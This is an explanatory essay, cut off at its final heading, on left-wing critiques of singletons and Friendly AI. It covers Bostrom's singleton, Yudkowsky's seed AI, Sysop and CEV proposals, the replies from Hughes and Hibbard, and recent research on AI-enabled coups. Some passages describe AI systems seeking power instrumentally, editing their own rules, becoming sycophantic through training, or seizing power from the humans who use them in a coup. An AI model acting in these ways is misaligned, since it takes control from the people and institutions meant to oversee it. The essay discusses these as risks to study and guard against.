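# Left-wing critiques of singletons and Friendly AI, and the replies to them

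## The proposals and the people who argued over them

Left-wing critiques of singletons and Friendly AI object to plans to place humanity's future in the care of one supreme authority, usually a benevolent machine. The plans came from transhumanists, who think everyone should be free to use technology to surpass the present limits of the human body and mind. The objections came from democratic socialists, Marxists, anarchists and a few others who worry that such plans concentrate power, escape democratic control and hide questions of class. The argument began around 2000 on mailing lists and personal web pages. One of the main early critics was a transhumanist himself, and another had transhumanist friends.

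### A machine that redesigns itself

The dispute starts from the idea of superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The definition covers only performance, not what a superintelligence would run on or how anyone would build one.

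In *The Plan to Singularity*, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself. Each redesign makes the program better at redesigning itself, until it far exceeds human ability. He called the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence "the Singularity". He wanted the work finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, but no seed AI had been built by either date. He feared that a war fought with nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules) would destroy humanity first.

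The argument that the first such system matters more than later ones has four steps. First, Yudkowsky (2001) pointed out in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that a machine which rewrites itself, adds hardware and runs on transistors much faster than neurons might go from human level to far beyond it very quickly by human standards. Second, intelligence leads to material power. A mind that could work out how proteins fold could order custom DNA from commercial laboratories, have other laboratories turn it into proteins, and so develop nanotechnology. Third, an agency with a decisive technological lead can use it to stop everyone else from catching up, a point Bostrom also made. Fourth, people cannot repair the goals of a machine that has surpassed them, so its makers must do whatever they intend to do about those goals beforehand. Anyone who accepts all four steps must conclude that the first system's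 goals determine nearly everything that follows.

Whether a singleton forms depends mostly on how fast machines improve. If they improve slowly, rival projects stay within reach of one another, and the more likely result is a multipolar world, with several independent powers and none able to overrule the others. Yudkowsky did not treat rapid improvement as certain. He proposed that every self-improving program should count its own improvements. If a program that normally made 1,000 a day suddenly made 50,000, it would stop improving itself and call its programmers. He added that such a burst might fade almost immediately.

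In July 2000 Yudkowsky and a few supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His original plan had called for an open-source design, an industry of contributors around it and, in the long run, money from Silicon Valley millionaires. After the founding he wrote in a note added to the plan that the Institute now expected a private research team to design the seed AI and did not intend to use an open-source approach, because he had come to think the job might need fewer resources. He presented this as a technical judgement, but it also had a political side, since a project that any programmer could have joined became one that a small group would carry out on everyone's behalf.

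### What Bostrom meant by a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines the most general term in the dispute. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to Bostrom, such an agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. He had used the term in informal remarks in 2002, and the note appeared in a philosophy journal in 2006.

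Many arrangements could count as a singleton, including a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine would be one if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. Bostrom's oddest example has no ruler, only a moral code that tells its followers to give preference to other followers. If enough people adopted the code and could monitor one another well enough, holdouts would have an interest in joining, and a sufficiently detailed code would then coordinate the whole world. Bostrom deliberately stretches the word "agency" to cover cases like this.

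A singleton also does not have to be uniform or meddlesome. It could contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does, and elected representatives could set its goals. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and go almost unnoticed in daily life. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

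The singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called this an open question but thought it more likely true than not. Part of his evidence is the historical growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to multinational bodies. Technology could push either way, since better surveillance and lie detection could make a singleton easier to establish, while widespread cryptography could make some kinds harder. The historical trend only weakly supports the last step to a singleton, because the same trend would appear if the world were heading toward a permanent handful of very large units.

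Bostrom's forecast of a singleton was not in itself a recommendation, and he wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. But he also gave reasons for favouring a good one, so critics have some basis for reading him as something of an advocate.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad, which is awkward for the left because socialists have wanted singletons too. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the sociologist James Hughes (2002) recalls that H. G. Wells expected humanity to learn from the carnage of modern war and establish a world socialist government. Such a state would meet Bostrom's definition if it had no rival. *Cosmos-politanism*, an essay on transhumanist visions of global order since the First World War, likewise describes socialist versions alongside liberal ones. An objection to singletons as such would therefore also apply to a fair part of the socialist tradition,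 unlike an objection to a particular way of creating or controlling one.

### Friendly AI, and why it need not rule

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for a self-improving AI designed so that its goals stay good for humanity. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introductory article, defines it more loosely as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. "Friendly" refers to the AI's behaviour, and Yudkowsky warned against reading it as a plan to copy the human friendship instinct into a machine. One of his quick summaries of the aim was "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".

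A Friendly AI does not have to govern anyone. A perfectly Friendly AI assigned to direct a city's traffic would just direct the traffic in a friendly way. Yudkowsky also imagined AIs of roughly human ability holding ordinary jobs, including one at the advertising firm DoubleClick that refuses to target banner ads for cigarette companies.

He did expect that the first AI well beyond the human level would become a single underlying operating system for the Solar System, which he called the Sysop Scenario (from "system operator"). People would do largely as they pleased, and the system would intervene when somebody tried to attack or torture somebody else. He thought this likely because an aggressor would eventually appear among many independent superintelligences. But he insisted that the AI would decide the matter from its values and the facts, without the programmers having a say. If no single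 entity could in fact be trusted with power, a Friendly AI would leave several independent civilisations in place.

Friendly AI and a singleton are distinct concepts that Yudkowsky's forecast joined. A critic who attacks Friendly AI as a bid to rule the world is attacking that forecast. This is fair because Yudkowsky held it, but a defender can give up the forecast and keep the concept of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky (2004) later revised the machine's proposed aim in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, arguing that it should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better.

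### Singularitarians, technoprogressives and socialists

Three political labels recur. One is "singularitarian", which means someone who expects superintelligence and thinks deliberate action should make its arrival go well. The word had earlier meant a believer in the Singularity. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) narrowed it to people who work to bring the Singularity about, and excluded anyone who wanted one only for themselves. The label is still in use, as in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, whose author has it on a business card.

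A technoprogressive is a left-of-centre supporter of radical technology who wants it regulated democratically and its benefits shared fairly. Hughes, in a passage that Amor Mundi reproduces, explained the idea by arguing that automation can liberate people from labour, but that only collective action will ensure it does so without impoverishing them. He contrasted this view with that of "bourgeois" futurists, who expect technology to end scarcity with no public policy at all or through free markets alone. A technoprogressive might settle for taxes and a basic income, but democratic socialists want to bring the economy, as well as the state, under democratic control by democratic means.

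The left was a minority in the transhumanist movement to which these people belonged. The movement's best-organised wing in the 1990s was the Extropians, a circle around the philosopher Max More that combined technological optimism with radical free-market politics. Hughes reports that in a poll of the Extropian mailing list in early 2002, 56 per cent identified as libertarian or as favouring anarchist self-government. Bostrom had organised the World Transhumanist Association in 1997 as a broader group. Its founding declaration supported no party, and the accompanying list of questions and answers allowed that a society might tax and redistribute so that poorer people could have enhancements too. In these years Bostrom professed little more than liberal democratic politics and an openness to argument about redistribution.

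Hughes was on the association's left and became its executive director. Utne's *The Next Digital Divide* describes him as a longtime left activist who founded a journal called *EcoSocialist Review* as a graduate student. He and Bostrom, critic and defender in this debate, later founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies together. Hughes also had opponents on the right. Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway*, a libertarian review of his book *Citizen Cyborg*, calls the book interesting but wrongheaded.

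Yudkowsky's politics are harder to classify. In the Principles he traced singularitarianism back to "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", the wish for a market society without a state, and like that tradition he was hostile to regulating technology. He also thought the selfishness of some transhumanist philosophies was partly an overreaction to Communism.

In an early version of his paper, Hughes called the Singularity a "techno-Rapture" for alienated enthusiasts. He wrote that it appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action, and that it would lift a technical elite while most likely wiping out everybody else. Yudkowsky (2002) replied on a mailing list on 6 January 2002, in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*. He wrote that believers in the Singularity offer specific technical arguments, which a critic has to address before attributing the belief to religious longing. He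 added that singularitarians were a separate group from the Extropians and included progressives. On collective action, he asked, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" Thirteen minutes later he sent a second message asking Hughes to remove the phrase "neo-Nazi" from the abstract, because it was based on one man who had tried to join a ring of transhumanist websites.

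In his March 2002 revision, Hughes partly conceded the first point, granting that belief in the Singularity, unlike other millenarian movements, is grounded in rational argument about measurable trends. He kept the sentence about the elite. Yudkowsky could reply that his Principles rule out a private Singularity by definition, but a rule about what members may want does not show what would happen. Hughes could also quote Hans Moravec, a computer scientist on the Extropian board, who had said that people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket".

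Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was one of two other early critics from outside the movement's left wing. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) opens with the charge that the Institute had failed to see how much safe AI depends on the political process. A person can hold that view without being a socialist, and Hibbard's remarks elsewhere do not suggest that he followed a party line. In a 2017 note on his web page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he wrote that AI-driven propaganda is what he fears most from AI, and that both the left and the right use such techniques.

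Dale Carrico, a rhetorician who places himself on the democratic left, opposes transhumanism altogether. The motto of his blog, Amor Mundi (2007), is about using technology to deepen democracy and using democracy to make technology benefit everyone. There he called Hughes a friend and a democratic socialist, and in 2005 the two had defended a guaranteed basic income on the same panel. They disagreed about whether the left could do any good inside the transhumanist movement. Carrico thought that a "big tent" for both socialists and market libertarians would mostly serve the libertarians, and he came to believe that talk of superintelligence in itself weakens democracy.

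Michael Anissimov, a defender who worked for the Singularity Institute, later moved far to the right. *Rise of the Neo-Reactionaries*, a news article that survives as a forum repost, lists him among bloggers who called themselves neoreactionaries, a group united only by opposition to democracy. The label dates from 2010, so it is weak evidence about the arguments he made before then, but it probably didn't reassure critics who had already suspected some of the defenders' thinking was anti-democratic.

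Marxist and anarchist writers joined the debate later. The Marxists tend to treat transhumanism as a capitalist project and ask who will own the machines. Anarchist transhumanists such as William Gillis reject any version of transhumanism that keeps the state, including Hughes's. The movement also has socialist members, such as Luis Arroyo, who belongs to the Democratic Socialists of America and moderates a left transhumanist group. Hughes interviewed him for Technoprogressive Hub's *Left Transhumanism*. Hughes was still taking part in the debate in November 2025, when he and the researcher Eli Sennesh appeared on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* to discuss the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it.

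### Four questions inside one complaint

A critic who calls these plans undemocratic may be objecting to how concentrated power would be, whose wishes would guide it, who authorised it, or who would gain. A plan can be open to one of these objections without being open to the others. For example, an elected world republic and a world dictatorship would concentrate power equally, since each is a singleton, but hardly anyone would call them equally objectionable.

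A machine might follow the wishes of its programmers, its owners or all of humanity. Even a machine that followed humanity's wishes perfectly would lack accountability if a private team had built it without asking anyone's permission. Accountability in the ordinary sense requires that the people affected authorised the power-holder, can demand explanations from it and can remove it. Hibbard's complaint about the political process is an objection of this kind, and better programming would not resolve it.

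Who gains is a separate question. In the 2001 version of Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario, the machine offers every living person a six-billionth of the Solar System. Few socialists have proposed a more equal division of property, but nobody would have voted on this one. In a world of competing AI companies, none of them supreme, power would be much less concentrated, but most of the gains might still go to shareholders. The 2002 exchange suffered from confusion between these questions. Hughes had predicted who would benefit, and Yudkowsky replied largely by pointing to whom singularitarians meant to benefit. His messages did not address who had given the Institute the job.

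## One authority with no rival

The objection from concentrated power starts from the premise that any ruler, however well-intentioned and carefully chosen, might make a ruinous mistake or become a tyrant. In the past, the checks on bad rulers have come largely from outside. Rivals overtake or defeat them, their subjects flee to other countries, and the sight of people living better elsewhere encourages revolt. A singleton by definition has no rival, so it would remove all these checks, and it might last forever. The objector concludes that many states with mediocre prospects are a better choice than one supreme authority with good prospects.

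### Bostrom's own list of dangers

Bostrom made most of this argument himself in the note that defined the term. He considered a bad singleton a major risk because, although states can go bad too, a singleton that does so takes a whole civilisation with it. In a divided world, several things limit the damage. A state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system may lose ground to its competitors. Other states may invade or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, foreign science may reach it, and a more flourishing society may serve as a model for reformers and revolutionaries. None of these checks would work against a bad singleton. It might also be permanent, if surveillance and mind control allowed it to stop every internal challenge before it started.

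Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could deliberately maintain a variety of societies. That might prevent stagnation, but it is a poor protection against tyranny, because the variety would last only as long as the singleton allowed it.

Libertarians reached the same worry for their own reasons. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states survive only if they can find reliable successors to their founders. While free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to demoralising foreign influences or fall dangerously behind. Caplan therefore considered the great dangers to be any technology that solves the problem of succession and any political movement towards world government. A machine that never aged would solve the problem of succession completely. On Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian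 government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more, though he admitted that the figure involved guesswork. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it by emigrating.

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a less alarming picture. It argues that a regime of this kind would first have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself, and that this path involves several unlikely steps. This is less reassuring about a superintelligent singleton than about ordinary dictators, because the singleton would have completed the hardest of those steps as soon as it existed.

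The left has its own reason to take the point about permanence seriously, because it has imagined benevolent world dictatorships before. Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, recalls H. G. Wells's novel *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), in which a technocratic "Dictatorship of the Air" takes over after a global war. It promotes science and eradicates religion for a hundred years. Its subjects are still strong enough to overthrow it, and when they do, the state withers away.

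### What a single authority could prevent

Bostrom thought a good singleton might be worth these risks because it could solve problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, and he gave four examples.

Arms races are the most familiar example. They are costly even when they do not end in war, and races in future weapons, such as those based on nanotechnology, might end in extinction. Another example is a race to colonize space. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which colonists hurrying to get ahead of one another burn up resources they could have shared.

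The third advantage Bostrom claimed for a singleton is the one most likely to appeal to socialists. Without one, a state, elite group or individual might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or to appropriate enormous resources. Bostrom conceded that this could also produce a singleton, but argued that one set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. The argument is good if the choice is between a world authority that people design in advance and one that somebody seizes. But it doesn't justify seizing that authority, and a private team that builds a supreme machine on humanity's behalf looks uncomfortably close to doing so.

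The fourth advantage is that a singleton could influence evolution by changing what competition rewards or forbidding some kinds of competition. Competition rewards whatever survives and multiplies, which need not be anything people value. Hughes gives the example of countries that compete by engineering workers for "some form of hyper-capitalism".

Yudkowsky made a similar case in *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), arguing that it is possible to create a singleton that won't do nasty things, and that this may be better than a world where agents can secure themselves only through constant defence and deterrence. One commenter replied that a singleton is an absolute power no matter who controls it, and that this alone made it terrifying.

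Bostrom later added a more urgent argument, which a commenter quotes in the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. If biotechnology became powerful enough, a single malicious use could start a pandemic that killed billions. Comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many such dangers. Bostrom also discussed the downsides, and said the strength of the argument depends on how likely it is that civilisation is this vulnerable.

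All of these arguments rely on the claim that independent powers cannot solve the problem by agreement. Bostrom wrote only that they "may" be unable to, and much of the dispute is about whether they actually are.

### Ten states and one

A hypothetical example helps show what the objection rests on. Suppose the world has ten independent states of equal population, each with a 10 per cent chance of falling into tyranny. The chance that all ten fall is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. The chance that at least one falls is about 65 per cent, since all ten escape about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If one world state with the same 10 per cent chance of tyranny replaces them, total tyranny becomes a billion times more likely.

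Yet the expected share of humanity living under tyranny is 10 per cent in both worlds, because on average one state in ten becomes a tyranny in the first, and there is a one in ten chance that everybody lives under one in the second. Someone who cared only about the expected share would have no reason to prefer either world.

The difference comes from recovery. Suppose that each free state faces the 10 per cent risk in every generation, and that a tyranny with free neighbours has an even chance of ending by the next one. In the world of ten states, the expected share of people under tyranny rises from 10 per cent and levels off at about 17 per cent, when as many people escape tyranny in each generation as fall into it. A world state that faces the same risk and cannot recover has a 65 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny by the tenth generation and an 88 per cent chance by the twentieth,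 and the chance approaches certainty over time.

This is a little unfair to the singleton. If technology can make a bad singleton permanent, perhaps it can do the same for a good one. Suppose the world state runs the 10 per cent risk only once, in the first generation, and the result lasts for ever. Then the choice is between a 10 per cent chance of permanent tyranny for everyone and a world in which about 17 per cent of people are always living under tyranny, so the singleton does better on average. The objector therefore needs a further premise that doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Good rule might decay more easily than bad rule, or tyranny over everybody, with no end and no one outside to help, might be more than ten times as bad as a tyranny over a tenth of humanity that eventually passes. Both seem plausible.

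Real states are not independent of each other either. A worldwide depression or a cheap new surveillance technology could push many of them in the same direction. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a shared cause turning all ten into tyrannies at once, and each state's total risk stayed at 10 per cent, the chance that all ten fall would rise from one in ten billion to about one in twenty. If they all fell, no free neighbour would remain to help any of them recover.

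Independent states may also destroy each other. Suppose the ten states run some risk of a war that ends civilisation, and that such a war would be just as bad as permanent tyranny over everyone. If we ignore smaller tyrannies, from which people can recover, the single state is safer once the risk of war passes a threshold. That threshold depends on how strongly the ten states' risks of tyranny are correlated.

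| How the ten states fail | Chance that all ten fall | Risk of war above which one state is safer |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Partly from a shared cause | about 5% | about 5% |
| Always together | 10% | any risk at all |

The first two thresholds fall by about half for someone who thinks permanent tyranny is only half as bad as the end of civilisation. The physicist Arthur Compton went much further. When he discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. On that view, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction justifies a singleton.

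The table assumes that the world state is created peacefully. Bostrom warned that it might not be, especially if one nation or group tried to impose a singleton on opponents who still had significant power. That risk has to be weighed against the wars a singleton would later prevent.

### Would a machine be corrupted?

A defender can also dispute the 10 per cent. Michael Anissimov did this in 2007, in a reply for the Singularity Institute that Hughes quotes. He argued that people fear a benevolent ruler because all rulers in history have been human, and power corrupts humans for evolutionary reasons. Someone in power benefits from rewarding allies and punishing enemies while they can, and people do this without consciously calculating it. He wrote that AIs "can be constructed entirely without selfish motivations", so they can be immune to this corruption. He added that great differences of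 power will be hard to avoid in the long term anyway, because technology will produce many kinds of beings with very different abilities.

The quoted passage claims only that an AI can be free of one human failing, but Hughes presents it as a claim that AI despotism would be completely trustworthy.

Yudkowsky made the same reply in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He wrote that the tendency to be corrupted by power is a biological adaptation with its own brain circuits, and that it would no more appear spontaneously in a Friendly AI than the machine's transistors would start to bleed. He argued that human brains make seizing power look righteous when it only benefits the person seizing it. He concluded that people should follow the rule of not cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when it really would be good for the tribe, though an AI with sound judgement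 would not need this rule.

The evolutionary premise is reasonable but incomplete. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on what natural selection implies about AI, grants that aliens produced by natural selection might well share our desire for dominance, and reports that optimists expect the analogy not to hold for machines. But selection does not require biology. If companies copy and extend the AI systems that win customers and drop the rest, the surviving systems will have whatever traits helped them win. A singleton would escape this pressure once it had no rivals, but the earlier competition would already have shaped it.

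An agent can also have a reason to seek power that is unrelated to allies, enemies or descendants, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. A machine whose only goal was to cure disease could have grounds for taking over the hospitals, then the budget, and then the government that sets the budget, even if it did not enjoy any of this.

Hughes had raised a different difficulty in a talk at a singularitarian conference, published as *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007). He said that an AI's motivations can drift or be edited, and illustrated this with a cartoon robot that swears on Wikipedia's entry for "Honor" not to kill anyone, then slips away to edit the entry. He was tired of hearing from singularitarians that "the code is pure". He allowed that perhaps somebody could write pure code, but said that perhaps medicine could also purify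 people, and that in either case anyone with vast power should be accountable.

Defenders have a good answer to part of this. An AI that can rewrite its goals will not necessarily do so, just as a person who hates murder would refuse a pill that made murder enjoyable. But this answer assumes that the machine already has the right goals and understands what each change will do, and it does not cover slow drift that the machine fails to notice or changes that somebody else makes.

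The way developers now build AI weakens the reply further. When Anissimov wrote, his colleagues expected programmers to design an AI's motives directly. Today's leading models instead acquire their dispositions through training, first on enormous amounts of human writing and then with rewards for approved answers, and no one can inspect a trained model and tell exactly what goals it has learned. One result is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they would like to hear, which arose without programmers writing it into the code or evolution selecting for it. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a 2026 LessWrong essay that mostly defends concentrated power, accepts that current AI is highly sycophantic and attributes the problem to the way developers train AI to be useful.

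That disproves the idea that an AI without our evolutionary history will be free of our vices, but it does not show that an AI with supreme power would become cruel or greedy. It mostly shifts the burden of proof, since defenders can no longer cite how a machine was made as evidence that its motives are pure. Even a large improvement might not be enough. If an AI cut the risk of tyranny from 10 per cent per generation to 1 per cent, and tyranny were still irreversible, the chance of ending up under it would reach 63 per cent after a hundred generations.

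### The people who control the machine

Anissimov's reply is about the machine's character, but people will build it, and Yudkowsky's warning about corruption applies to them. If they can still change the machine's goals after it becomes supreme, corruptible people control an incorruptible machine, and if they can't, nobody can repair a mistake. A defender can answer that a good enough machine would need no repair, which may be true, but then the builders have to get it right the first time.

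The people who build an AI may not stay in control of it. In *SIAI CV critique*, Hibbard predicted that the United States government would take over any true AI developed by a small group such as the Singularity Institute. Officials might first invite the group to cooperate, provided its members could get security clearances. He pointed out that the government had once tried to suppress publications on cryptography because they threatened its ability to break foreign codes, and that the Department of Defense was already investing heavily in AI. If Hibbard was right, the Institute's intentions mattered less than either side in the early debate assumed.

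By the 2020s this was no longer a remote possibility. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that a race with China to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. It granted the racers' main assumption, that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and examined what else would follow.

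Seeking a decisive advantage over foreign rivals through AI would give them a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. It would also increase the danger of losing control, because an advantage so large would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. A machine that could overpower foreign armies could also overpower its own country's institutions, so the company, project leader or security officials who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States. A coup would become far easier, and the survival of democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people who had built the machine quickly, in secret and without consulting the public.

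Katzke and Futerman argue as defenders of liberal democracy rather than as socialists, and they address people who hope to defend it by winning the race. Their argument also depends on the military assumption, so the danger of a coup shrinks if AI improves slowly enough for rivals to keep pace.

Katzke and Futerman also reply to Bostrom's claim that independent powers may be unable to restrain themselves. They describe an arms race as a trust dilemma, whereas many people think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, two states that both hold back get 10 points each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state does best to race if it expects its rival to race, and to hold back if it expects restraint. So the two sides need a way to check on each other rather than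 a ruler above both. The argument's weak point is that its payoffs hold only if governments agree about the dangers. A government confident of controlling its machine might value victory at much more than 2.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues examined in more detail the domestic danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. Overthrowing a government has always required soldiers to obey and officials to keep things running, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. AI systems that did this work would remove that obstacle. Davidson and colleagues were especially concerned about AI workforces loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties trained into a system before others adopt it, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful AI abilities. A participant in the online discussion added that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems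 with seizing power and could not easily use humans to keep them in check, so a human coup might let those systems take power for themselves.

This research fills a gap in the older objection. Hughes and Hibbard worried about who would control a benevolent machine, but they said little about how a small group would go from running a laboratory to running a government. The research also suggests that one of the advantages Anissimov cited is a risk, because a machine with no ambitions of its own would be very useful to people trying to seize power.

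The 2026 LessWrong essay takes the opposite view of the people who would hold power. It estimates a 90 to 99 per cent chance of good or very good results if one person gained lasting control of a superintelligence. It argues that past rulers were cruel largely because they were greedy, badly informed or afraid of losing power, and that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no reason to be any of these. Such a ruler could also be generous while giving up almost nothing. The essay argues that secure power "probably purifies", because the average person has more empathy than sadism and would become better over centuries of safety and honest advice.

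*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* makes an ingenious argument with hardly any evidence behind it, as its author more or less admits. Nobody has ever held power that secure, so history can neither support nor refute the claim. A commenter summed up the thesis as "the real dictatorship has never been tried" and objected that people who hurt others whenever it profits them are simply bad people. It is also doubtful that the ruler would get honest advice, because the author concedes that a ruler could order the machine to flatter. Even the optimistic estimate leaves a 1 to 10 per cent chance that things go badly wrong for everyone, and the upper end equals the risk given for the invented world state.

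The essay's case against the alternative, in which many people have powerful AI, is stronger. If that AI could invent new weapons and build still more powerful AI, one vicious or careless owner might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Preventing that might require watching everyone, and whoever did the watching would hold the concentrated power that the arrangement was supposed to avoid. In the ten-state example, the objection to singletons depends on a failure in one state staying there, so that the relevant risk is the one in ten billion chance that all ten fail. If a single failure can destroy everybody, the relevant risk becomes the 65 per cent chance that at least one state fails.

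People who study the question without any commitment to socialism are divided. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single dominant AI project, concedes that decentralised development could make it harder to maintain high safety standards. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which Davidson wrote with Rose Hadshar, argues against merging the projects because of the risk of concentrated power, but describes that judgement as very uncertain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what to do if the first successful project might become a world government anyway. It recommends, among other things, that the project run under an explicitly temporary arrangement with a time limit. That addresses permanence directly, provided that someone outside the project is still strong enough to enforce the limit when the time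 is up.

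## Ruling by what people would want

A supreme authority would be less alarming if it did only what the people under it wanted. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was Yudkowsky's attempt to specify such an authority, but the machine would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, which may be very different from what they say they want. Rulers have often claimed to understand people's interests better than the people do, and Hughes compared CEV to one example, the Leninist party.

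### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduced the idea with an example in which a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. A friend who knows where it is and silently hands him box A has done what Fred asked without helping him.

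Most questions are harder than this. Suppose somebody asks Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. He would need years of education and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he would become. Yet his present wishes are still relevant. Although he has never seen a paperclip, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

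Yudkowsky called the procedure for working out a volition "the dynamic". An AI would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed and predict what they would want if they were improved in four ways. They would know more, as in the diamond example. They would think faster, which he extended to include thinking better, so that someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler one. They would be more like the people they wish they were. And they would have "grown up farther together", meaning the AI would model how they influence one another as well as what each would conclude alone.

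Yudkowsky's account of what people would want relies heavily on their wish to be better people. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, hopes to outgrow his own, and would be horrified by his plan if he hated less. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition because it violates a standard Fred already holds.

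People's wishes would also govern the procedure itself. The AI would ignore any desire that Fred would not want it to count, and it would rewrite or replace the procedure if people turned out to want that.

### Why it is not a majority vote

Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far an AI should trust its predictions. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain his volition to Fred as he is now. At short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

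Coherence is strong agreement among many people's volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Yudkowsky wrote that a minor, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. He gave no formula, but for illustration, if a muddled supporter counts for a tenth as much as a firm opponent, the 60 per cent contribute 6 points and the 10 per cent contribute 10.

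He also wanted it to be easier to block something than to bring it about. As a volition became more remote and uncertain, it would lose its power to require actions much sooner than its power to forbid them. In his example, there is an 80 per cent probability that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That is a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

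If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky later explained that "coherent" meant the AI should act only where people agree and keep the other possibilities open, not that people were sure to agree.

One of his reasons for expecting agreement was that hatreds cancel out. The wishes of Israelis who hate Palestinians oppose those of Palestinians who hate Israelis, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. But hatreds cancel out only when the two sides are evenly matched. When a large group hates a small one, most of the large group's hatred remains.

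### An initial dynamic and a Last Judge

Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point, an "initial dynamic" for finding out what humanity would like to have instead. The answer might be a different AI, a legislature, a constitution or nothing at all, in which case the system would shut itself down. For the same reason, he did not propose a machine that gives each person their own wish. A collective procedure can decide to become an individual one, but separate individual procedures cannot redesign the rules for how they interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

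Further on in the same paper, he changed his mind and decided that the rules about coherence and influence, including the bias towards blocking, might belong to a later society and not to the initial dynamic. He worried that they would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace, and thought a strong enough majority might need to rewrite the dynamic outright, without a compromise. The paper therefore leaves the protection of the firm 10 per cent in doubt.

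As a possible last safeguard, Yudkowsky suggested that the programmers could appoint a "Last Judge", someone known for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to approve or reject the predicted outcome. Nobody could adjust it. He allowed the programmers at most about three attempts, because people who keep rejecting outcomes until they find one they like are choosing the outcome themselves.

The judge would have to tell a real disaster from a good future that was merely shocking. Yudkowsky considered it guaranteed that something about even a very good future would horrify people today, just as most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. The judge's power would end once the machine was irrevocably in motion.

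### Hughes and the enlightened despots

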